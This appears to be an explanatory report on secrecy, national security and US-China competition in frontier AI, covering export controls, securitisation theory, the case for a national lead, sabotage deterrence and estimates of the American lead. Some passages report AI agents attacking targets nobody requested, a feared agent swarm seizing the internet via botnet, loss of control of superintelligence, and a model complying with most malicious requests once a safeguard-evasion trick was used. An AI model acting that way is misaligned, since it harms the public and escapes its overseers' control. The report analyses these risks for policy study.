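# Secrecy, national security and international cooperation in frontier AI development

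## What are the two approaches, and how does secrecy bear on them?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with unreleased models at or beyond that level. A small number of companies, called frontier developers, train nearly all of these models. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and the Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Many officials now regard the models as a source of national power, and there are two broad, competing approaches to managing it. The first holds that a single country or group of allies must stay ahead of its rivals, and the second that states should develop or restrain the technology under shared arrangements. Both raise questions of secrecy, because somebody has to decide who may know how the models work and what they can do.

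### What states try to control

Officials cannot act on AI directly, so they target its inputs. Chips are the easiest to control because training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised processors, which are physical, expensive and hard to make. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describes the design of advanced chips as the only input in which the United States holds a monopoly. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration used that monopoly to impose increasingly strict export controls. A sweeping package in October 2022 also drew in Japan and the Netherlands, which are home to makers of chip-manufacturing machines. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 Cairo Review essay hostile to the controls, says both countries took part unwillingly.

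Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Someone who steals a copy can run the model without paying to train it, though running it at scale still takes chips. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models more capable. They are harder to protect than weights because engineers who change employers still remember them.

That puts skilled people on the list too, but the policies toward them conflict. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for how states should compete over advanced AI, includes easier immigration for AI scientists. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most tasks), counts visa limits on Chinese AI researchers among the measures that a sense of threat has made possible. A government that wants to lead has a reason to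 adopt both policies, even though they partly apply to the same people.

### Why the two positions overlap

The national-lead position is the view that one country, or a group of allies, must stay ahead of rivals in frontier AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) start from the claim that AI could greatly amplify a state's power and, as their title indicates, oppose negotiated limits. The position is compatible with a government buying from private developers, regulating them, or taking them over. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* traces public interest in takeover to early 2026, when the US Department of War clashed with Anthropic over military use of its models.

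Multilateral cooperation means rules, institutions or projects that three or more states share. One example is the network of government AI safety institutes that grew out of Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. An arrangement between two states is bilateral, like the AI dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026. An allied arrangement joins any number of states that are already on the same side.

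The number of states in an arrangement is therefore a poor guide to which approach it serves. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands all apply chip controls, but the purpose is to hold back a fourth state. A better guide is whether the rival is a member bound by the same rules, though this doesn't settle every case. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would enforce standards that make military AI systems distinguishable from civilian ones. They argue that rivals share an interest in this. Such a cartel could plausibly include both the United States and China while excluding most of the world.

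A state can pursue a lead and sign agreements at the same time. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while each kept trying to outdo the other. A treaty can even serve a state's self-interest. The leading country may want one that preserves the ranking, while a country that is behind may want one that obliges the leader to share. The two approaches conflict over whether a state should accept limits on its own frontier developers in return for limits on a rival's. Dodge and Hochberg's title rejects such a trade outright. Someone who holds the national-lead position less strictly might accept it if the limits left the lead intact and each side could check the other's compliance.

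Checking is the hard part, partly because of secrecy. Vaynman and Volpe point out that civilian and military uses of AI are closely integrated and often work the same way, so to tell them apart, inspectors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets.

### How AI becomes a matter of security

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account of how any issue acquires this status in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Their theory is called securitisation, and Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sets out its steps. A speaker with some authority declares that something with a claim to survival, usually the state, faces an existential threat. If an audience accepts the claim, the speaker gains licence for exceptional measures that normal political rules would not allow. A declaration that the audience does not accept is only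 a "securitising move". Before an issue is securitised, it may be outside politics altogether, or it may be a matter of ordinary political debate and legislation.

The steps apply fairly easily to AI. In a book with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and others, the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger wrote that states will rush to be first with AGI and that "a security dilemma of existential nature awaits". (In a security dilemma, one state's defensive steps look aggressive to others, who respond, and everybody ends up less safe.) Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes the line to attack it, and criticizes the book for calling AI both a determinant of world order and an indiscriminate source of instability. In the theory's terms, Kissinger and his co-authors were speakers making a move. The nation was what was under threat, and the measures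 proposed since then include export controls, tighter secrecy and state takeover. A security framing presents AI development in this way, chiefly as a matter of national survival or power.

It is harder to say whether anyone "accepted" it, and the theory is weak here. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, call the audience one of the least developed concepts in the original version. Several audiences may matter, and they may disagree. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Tony Blair failed to win over the British public but won the vote in Parliament, which was enough. Floyd, in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*, does not require an audience's approval. For her, a securitisation succeeds when somebody names a threat, a relevant actor then changes its behaviour, and the speaker justifies the change by citing that threat.

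The two tests give different results for chips. In autumn 2022 Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, gave a speech linking advanced computing to national security, and the export controls followed in October. That looks like a success by Floyd's test but is doubtful by the 1998 test, since export control is an established regulatory power and the administration did not need a public audience to agree before using it.

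Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that China's central government also presents AI as a security matter in order to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. People who do not seek a national lead use security language too. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, examined 25 statements from government agencies, scientific organisations and the media. They found two kinds of language, one used to name adversaries and justify extraordinary measures, the other to describe risks and favour prevention through ordinary regulation. They also found a tension between treating AI as a national security issue and treating it as a danger to all humanity, which scholars call "macrosecuritisation".

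Advocates of cooperation often frame the risk as a danger to all humanity. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay criticising the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, draws on Sears (2023), who used historical cases to argue that when states treat a shared danger as a matter of national security, joint efforts to protect humanity tend to fail. The pattern may be real, but its cause is uncertain. Intense rivalry could lead states both to frame the danger in national terms and to fail to cooperate, in which case changing the language would not help much.

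Agreement on words can also mislead. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured which words occur near "safety" more often than chance would predict in official texts from the European Union, the United States and China. The word most strongly associated with it was "health" in the EU texts, "robustness" in the American texts and "stability" in the Chinese texts. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. They conclude that the three governments are using the same vocabulary to regulate different things. That seems too strong, because word patterns cannot show what officials do, and the American texts include a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Still, the findings are a reason not to read much into a joint declaration on "AI safety" before seeing what it requires each signatory to do.

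Securitisation theory cannot establish whether a threat is real. George W. Bush persuaded a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein held usable weapons of mass destruction, but Iraq had no such weapons. However, real threats also need speakers to present them and audiences to accept them, and some critics of the theory want governments to securitise climate change because they think the danger is underrated. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, says that American beliefs about China's methods are shaping policy "whether fully substantiated or not". That may well be right as a description of how policy is made, but testing the beliefs takes evidence about chips, models and thefts.

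The theory's founders thought it was generally better to handle issues outside security politics, according to a contribution to the *Securitization Forum* on Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog. Readers who apply the theory to AI should allow for that preference, and for the criticism, published elsewhere on the blog, that the theory describes a process but falls well short of a full causal explanation.

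### Confidentiality, protection against theft, and classification

People use the word "secrecy" for practices that different groups carry out for different purposes, and they can easily treat an argument for one practice as an argument for the rest.

Commercial confidentiality is a company's choice to withhold information from competitors, customers and the public for business reasons. The information may include training methods, data sources, costs and release plans. Contracts and trade-secret law support this confidentiality. The company can waive it at any time, and a court or a regulator with the right powers can override it.

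Security against theft aims to stop spies, criminals and disloyal employees from copying weights or algorithmic secrets. It limits who has these assets more than what people know about the model. A developer can guard its weights closely and still publish the results of safety tests, so calling for better security does not necessarily mean calling for less openness about risk. Some results are harder to publish safely. A detailed account of how a model helped to design a pathogen, for example, could help a malicious reader even if the weights are never stolen.

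Under state classification, the government decides what to keep secret. Once an official judges that disclosure would damage national security, access requires a clearance and a need to know, and unauthorised disclosure can be a crime. In the United States, Executive Order 13526 of 2009 applied this system to information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. A company's own research mostly falls outside these categories until the company works under a government contract or the state takes control of the work. (Nuclear weapons design is an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts it regardless of who produced it.) How closely a government works with frontier developers therefore affects how much it can classify.

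Trade secrecy and classification can look alike from outside. The Cairo Review predicted in 2025 that American developers and their government were moving towards closed development, in which the most advanced capabilities stay unreleased and even US allies cannot tell how close anyone is to AGI. Which kind of secrecy is responsible makes little difference to an ally in that position, but it matters a good deal to anyone trying to get the information out. A disclosure law may be enough for a trade secret, whereas classified material needs a recipient with clearance or an official willing to declassify it.

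### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability narrowly enough to test cases against the definition. Accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court or an audit office, but also a superior or a journalist. The obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. Consequences range from fines to a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum may impose them. For instance, an ombudsman can expose a failure and leave it to parliament to act.

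Publishing information does not meet this definition. Bovens holds that accountability often needs transparency, but a report addressed to the general public does not oblige anyone to read it, question it or respond. He also distinguishes accountability from public participation, which gives people influence before a decision but does not include judgement afterwards. The definition does allow a forum to work in private, so a legislative committee with security clearances could hold a secret programme to account if it received honest information and had the power to act on it.

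### Who would hear about a dangerous capability?

Suppose a frontier developer tests an unreleased model and finds that it can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. If no law or agreement applies, the developer decides whom to tell, and commercial confidentiality allows it to tell nobody.

Under a national-lead approach, the company's executives would most likely inform a security agency or a government testing body. Officials would then choose which allies to tell. They would try to keep the finding from the rival state, and quite possibly from the public, since a government may also want to use a tool for breaking into networks. If they brought the work under state control and classified it, the engineers who made the discovery could lose the right to discuss it with colleagues elsewhere.

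Under a multilateral arrangement, the developer would report a capability to a national authority, which would notify a shared body or the other member states, including the rival if it had joined. The notice could describe the capability, the test that revealed it and the safeguards in place, without disclosing the weights or the training methods. It would still reveal that the capability is attainable, and a rival that learns this may try harder to get it. But a rival that hears nothing may assume something worse than the truth. Karl Mueller argues in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, regardless of its actual state. An allied arrangement would notify only friendly governments.

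Bovens would call the developer accountable only if each recipient, once informed, also had some power to act. A security agency can ask hard questions and may be able to stop a release, but it might also be the developer's customer for the capability in question. A shared international body has less of that conflict of interest, but it could do little with the notice unless its members gave it the power to inspect and penalize.

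## Why do some argue that one country must lead?

The case for a national lead rests on four premises. Advocates word them differently and seldom write them all down, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Very capable AI is coming within a few years.
2. It will give whoever has it great military and economic power.
3. Rivals will build it no matter what the leading country does.
4. An authoritarian lead would be worse than a democratic one.

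The conclusion is that democracies, which in practice means the United States, must stay ahead.

American officials tend to assert that their country must lead in AI without explaining what it would win. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described China getting ahead as America's "biggest risk" on AI, as Seth reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). Kumari quotes President Trump in *AI slow down* (2026) as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The fuller arguments come from people who work or have worked at frontier developers.

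### From Aschenbrenner's essays to Anthropic's scenarios

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AGI was plausible by 2027. AI systems would then take over AI research, he argued, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything, could follow within about a year. At that pace, a lead of a year or two would matter as much as a lead of decades in ordinary military technology. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his prediction that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He wanted the United States to guard its research against Chinese spies, and eventually to run a government project. He also saw a comfortable lead as a safety margin, because a country two years ahead, unlike one only two months ahead, could spend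 part of that time making its systems safe.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a less dramatic case by describing two futures. In the first, the United States tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from distilling American models (training their own on the outputs). American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, and democracies use that lead to set the rules. In the second, the United States leaves the loopholes open, and Chinese models trail by only a few months. China puts AI to use faster than America does, and Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries because they are cheap. Anthropic is wary of the word "race" because it sees no finish line after which one side has won.

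Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, and Anthropic fears that AI could remove that limit. Anthropic also expects a government that controls a new military capability to deploy it within weeks. It argues that a close race makes everybody less careful, because companies feel pressure to release models sooner and governments hesitate to regulate.

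Anthropic backs this last point with figures on Chinese developers. Only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. When US government testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. Chinese developers therefore seem to take fewer precautions, but a bigger lead wouldn't necessarily make American developers take more, because American companies also race each other. Miles Brundage argues in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues that commercial rivalry is already leading companies to cut corners. Neither of Anthropic's scenarios includes an American developer losing control of its own system.

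### A lead as time to slow down

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive put more weight on that last possibility. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on developers to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. Amodei wrote that AI systems were increasingly building their own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had that summer attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He argued that developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability and spent it making systems behave as intended.

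Amodei argues, in Bauschard's summary in *The Race to What?* (2026), that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead, since Chinese projects could overtake them after that. He thinks being overtaken would be dangerous even if the Chinese projects kept control of their systems, because they could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore wants a lead "as large as possible", a phrase that echoes the Biden administration, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

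Amodei values a lead in AI because it gives the leader time to be cautious. He also wants constraints on American companies. Outside evaluators would work inside each developer, companies in democracies would agree on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would eventually try to coordinate with China. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the plan for China has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that the "Race to the Top" he hopes to start does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Trump, by contrast, called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

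However, Amodei wants the American lead to give developers a year or two, and in May Anthropic put that lead at "at least several months". Anthropic's goal is a lead of 12 to 24 months in 2028, but Amodei expects the dangerous swarm within a year, so developers would need the time well before chip controls could supply it. The problem is smaller if months are the wrong measure. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the real American edge at about nine times China's AI compute. The problem is also smaller if China slows down too, because the United States would then use up less of its lead. Amodei's version of the argument therefore gives even a firm believer in American primacy a reason to want an agreement that both sides can check.

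Amodei also wants democracies to use their lead to deter adversaries. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. Katzke and Futerman quote an earlier essay in which he wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". This conflicts with using the lead for safety, because once democracies have used up their lead on safety work, they no longer have it as a deterrent.

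Anthropic also has money at stake. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that the company is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doesn't want its chief executive to set the pace. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University notes that Anthropic also competes with Chinese open-source models, as Stan reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). These interests are a good reason to check Amodei's claims with people who have no financial stake, though they don't make him wrong.

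### Would a lead be decisive?

Katzke and Futerman identify two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The new system has to bring a sudden leap, since rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress. It also has to defeat existing deterrents, above all nuclear weapons.

James Fearon, in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence. An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of an enemy's weapons at once, and could never test the plan under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep its systems off networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead. Fearon concludes that even a state with a massive economic and conventional military advantage couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. His argument is persuasive about invasion but applies less to theft, sabotage or economic pressure, which nuclear weapons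 have never reliably prevented. Fearon worries more that AI will put weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups, and being ahead of China would not by itself protect anyone from that threat.

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, object to the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" that brings decisive advantage merely by existing. (Martell was the US Department of Defense's first chief digital and AI officer.) They expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology like electricity, useful in many fields but only once people put it to work. They follow Jeffrey Ding, who argues that national technological power depends mainly on how well a country spreads technology through its economy and society. Bauschard applies the same reasoning to drones, arguing that a better AI model does not supply the minerals, factories, engineers or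 trained units, and that the country with the best model in September may not have it in October.

These critics don't want the United States to fall behind. Chessen and Martell call American leadership in AGI vital, and propose an open, civilian programme modelled on the Apollo moon landings. If the critics are right, a few months' lead in models matters much less than Aschenbrenner supposed, and secrecy does more harm, because businesses and agencies struggle to adopt what they aren't allowed to know about.

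Anthropic accepts some of this. It ranks model intelligence first, but it also lists domestic adoption and global distribution as fronts in the competition. In its pessimistic scenario, China shifts the balance of power even though its models are slightly weaker.

Amodei's best reply is that AI could itself do the work of adoption. He imagines a data centre that holds 100 million geniuses, with 10 million working on drone manufacture, for example, and another 10 million on weapons research. A country three years behind might then resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. But the Marines already had their rifles, ships and supply lines, so the comparison leaves out the slow work of equipping a force. The disagreement is over how much AI can speed up building factories and training armies. Nobody has direct evidence on that, because no country has such a system.

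### Why racing might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that even if a lead would be decisive, racing for it would be a mistake on the racers' own assumptions.

If Chinese leaders believe that an American superintelligence would neutralise their nuclear deterrent, they have reason to stop the project before it succeeds. The United States could retaliate, but a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres might look less risky to them than being left permanently defenceless. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the United States could avoid such an attack. China might not understand the stakes, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no need to race. The United States might hide the project, but its demand for energy, chips and staff would probably give it away. Or China might hold off because it expects to win, in which case it is close behind and the United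 States has no time to spare for safety.

Protecting the research has a similar drawback. Shutting out spies would prevent China from keeping up by stealing, as the Soviet Union did with the Manhattan Project, but it would also make an attack more attractive.

Haste also makes it more likely that developers lose control. Katzke and Futerman argue that one country would gain a decisive advantage only from a very rapid jump in capability, which would also leave the least time to work out how to control the resulting system. Losing control would be most dangerous with a system able to defeat any army. Even if the project stayed under control, it would give a small group, perhaps one company or agency, the same advantage over its fellow citizens that it gave the country over its rivals.

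The argument about war is the least certain. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the countries that fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict, but players in a game risk nothing by attacking. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter in Kreps and colleagues, argues instead that the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. But rivals have little reason to be transparent during a race.

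The argument applies more strongly to Aschenbrenner than to people who think a lead is valuable but not decisive, because they have less reason to fear a preventive attack. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish keeping a general technological advantage from racing to superintelligence.

They model the choice as a trust dilemma, a game in which both sides prefer mutual restraint but neither wants to be the only one holding back. With their illustrative numbers, the payoffs to one state are:

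| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

(Their table swaps the 0 and the 2, contradicting their description of the game.) If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%.

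That bar is low because of the numbers chosen. If the payoff for racing alone were 12 instead of 2, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the disagreement between Aschenbrenner and his critics is about the size of that payoff, or how good it would be to win alone after allowing for war, loss of control and concentrated power.

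Katzke and Futerman also give an example that supports the other side. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence if it built one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally bad and cares only about its own survival, it will build. This conclusion depends mostly on the premise that rivals will go ahead regardless. An agreement that cut the 20% to 5%, with inspections good enough for Washington to believe it, would make building the riskier choice.

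The New Indian Express describes another model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the two sides can have different incentives. In an outcome called "Subversion", the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to catch up. The newspaper's commentator thinks Amodei assumes this case and recommends chip controls in response. In the model, however, the country behind stops sprinting when it starts to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its chip supply doesn't change that view. Agreement also becomes harder to reach in the model as the winner's advantage grows. If so, officials who insist that only winning matters may be helping to create the race they describe.

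### Deterrence by sabotage

If a bid for dominance invites sabotage, states might deter such bids by threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed this in the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, written with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

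Under MAIM, a state that sees a rival trying to gain sole control of superintelligence disables the rival's project. It might start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Each state knows the others can do this, so none tries to gain sole control. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the major powers are already roughly in this position, because large AI projects are fairly easy to damage. To make it more stable, they want governments to spell out how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and open some of their projects to inspection. They oppose a crash American programme, partly because China would probably respond before it was finished. They still want the United States to compete, in chip-making for instance, so MAIM would allow a country to lead but limit how far it could press that lead.

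Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work as a deterrent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites two of them, the strategist Michael Mazarr and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who looked for the changes MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. One problem is that nobody has agreed what would trigger sabotage. Training runs grow gradually, as does the share of AI research done by AI, so a government could cross a rival's line without knowing it. In a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued that a line need not be exact to deter, and that governments can make it clearer by talking to each other. An inexact line may be enough to make the leading country cautious, but it is less help to the rival's officials, who have to decide when to attack.

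They may also see too little to decide. MAIM relies on espionage and on data centres being so large that they are hard to hide. But satellite pictures show how much computing power a state has and very little about how the state is using it. The New Indian Express observes that a data centre where an AI is training its own successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. Inspections would help, but a state preparing a secret bid is the most likely to refuse them.

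The last difficulty is that sabotage could start the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent. Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that a state can begin with small, deniable attacks and leave room to negotiate. In a discussion of how to avert such attacks in Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller notes that a victim who can't identify the attacker has trouble threatening to punish it. That makes covert sabotage less likely to start a war, but more tempting to use early or against projects that threaten nobody. MAIM is more convincing as a warning to a government planning a bid for dominance than as an arrangement that two governments could depend on for years.

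### How the argument looks from Beijing

The first three premises support the argument for a Chinese lead as well as an American one. China's 2017 national AI plan called the technology a new focus of international competition and aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten the country's political, institutional and ideological security and its critical information infrastructure. He also accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere, The Korea Times reported. Anthropic similarly fears that AI in China's hands could threaten American infrastructure.

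Chinese officials treat development as an interest that deserves protection in its own right. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China launched in 2023, opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. A coalition of democracies that denied chips to its adversaries would offend on both counts. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, found a contradiction in it, since Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation while he proposes ways to slow China down. (The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, carried both remarks, so they show the official line better than they show the range of Chinese opinion.)

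The most substantial Chinese argument concerns nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman report that Chinese strategists emphasise "asymmetric strategic stability", in which peace depends on each power remaining vulnerable to the other. China has far fewer warheads than the United States, so it has more to fear from an American AI system that could find or disable them. Beijing might therefore be unable to accept an American lead large enough to make Washington feel safe.

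The American argument differs from its Chinese counterpart only in claiming that an authoritarian lead would be worse. The essay *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that authoritarianism is internal to a country and does not make it a threat to others. This dismisses the threat too quickly. Anthropic points to Chinese hacking of foreign companies and governments, and to exports of surveillance technology that help autocrats elsewhere, although democracies hack foreign governments too. Katzke and Futerman's worry about concentrated power is harder to answer. The relevant comparison is between China and the United States as they would be after one of them had built superintelligence, and advocates of an American lead need to explain why Congress, the courts and the voters could still control whoever ran the superintelligence.

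## How large is the American lead, and would slowing down lose it?

Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Most estimates from late 2026 put the best Chinese models about half a year behind the best American ones. But Chinese developers get part of their progress from American work, so they would probably slow down somewhat too if American developers did.

### Measuring a lead in months

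To express a lead in months, an analyst takes an American model's score, notes its release date, and finds the date when a Chinese model first matched it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 at the end of March 2025. A model in Alibaba's Qwen3 series passed both in July 2025, with 145.3. China was therefore seven months behind if the analyst starts from o1, and four if the analyst starts from Gemini. OpenAI's o3 had scored about 147 in April 2025, and DeepSeek's V3.2 still fell short of that in December, nearly eight months later. (The scores have margins of error, and those for o3 and the Qwen model overlap, so Qwen may really have matched o3 after three months.)

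Points don't convert neatly into months either. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points equal about seven months. But Epoch AI also finds that since January 2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points and only four months. The two measures can differ partly because a big release widens the gap in points immediately, while the gap in months grows only as time passes.

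The American lead almost disappears on some benchmarks. Stanford's 2026 AI Index called the performance gap "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7% ahead in March, according to MeriTalk's *US-China AI Model Gap Narrows as US Leads in Data Centers*. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, traces the 2.7% to Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the answer they prefer. Such votes are poor at separating strong models from weaker ones. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), people preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, although the smaller model does considerably worse on some other tests.

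Comparing release dates also understates the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush to release theirs, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. Its author would add about two months to the lead for this reason, but calls that a personal estimate.

### Current estimates

In December 2026 ChinaTalk put China about 6 to 7 months behind, relying mainly on Epoch's average since 2023. The headline figure seems to leave out the extra two months. ChinaTalk also estimated that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers couldn't follow American work, using a calculation from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The top American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should produce a lead of about 13 months.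 The institute estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

The result fits the observed gap well, but the evidence on distillation is thin. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* also reports that the gap could almost double without distillation, but its source, Saif Khan, has published with the institute, so this is hardly independent confirmation. The conversion rate between compute and time is uncertain too. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put a tenfold compute advantage at one to two years, whereas the institute's rate puts it at about 11 months.

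Amodei wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That range is the usual upper limit of the lead, so it is compatible with a typical lead of six months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported the same month that the newest Epoch comparison put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

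The UK AI Security Institute found a smaller gap in July, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. On cyber tasks, leading Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

| Source | What it compares | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 on average (range 4–14) |
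| Epoch AI in Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | One Chinese and one American model | 6–7 |
| ChinaTalk, December 2026 | Chinese and American models | 6–7, or 13–14 without following |
| Amodei in WPXI, November 2026 | Chinese and American models | Rarely more than 6–12 |
| UK institute in NDTV, July 2026 | Chinese open-weight and closed models, on cyber tasks | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 on average |

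People often use the last kind of comparison as a stand-in for China, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. But it leaves out closed Chinese models, such as Qwen3-Max, and can include open American ones.

American officials have commented on the size of the lead but have not offered measurements. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in June that China was "trailing substantially", in a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), but gave no number. After DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put the lead at three to six months (Fox Business, *China closes gap in AI model development*). He later put it at "six to nine months" (80,000 Hours, *China’s AI runs on American chips*).

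### How followers catch up

ChinaTalk says Chinese developers are "drafting", like a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to escape the wind. The best-documented form is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American developers now spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning and related methods, in which a model tries problems repeatedly and the developer rewards the successes. A follower can avoid using much of that compute by distilling the finished model. Hindustan Times reports that when DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

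Chinese companies have distilled American models on a large scale. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three of them had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions, according to Toner's Senate testimony (2026). By September it had counted five companies and over 180 million messages in five months. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the gains in its Kimi K3 model. Interconnected, a technology blog, objects to blaming a whole country for what three developers did.

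Epoch guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed severalfold, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. It also warns that distilled models can do well on the tests they were tuned for and worse elsewhere. If that applies to Chinese models, the benchmark estimates understate the American lead.

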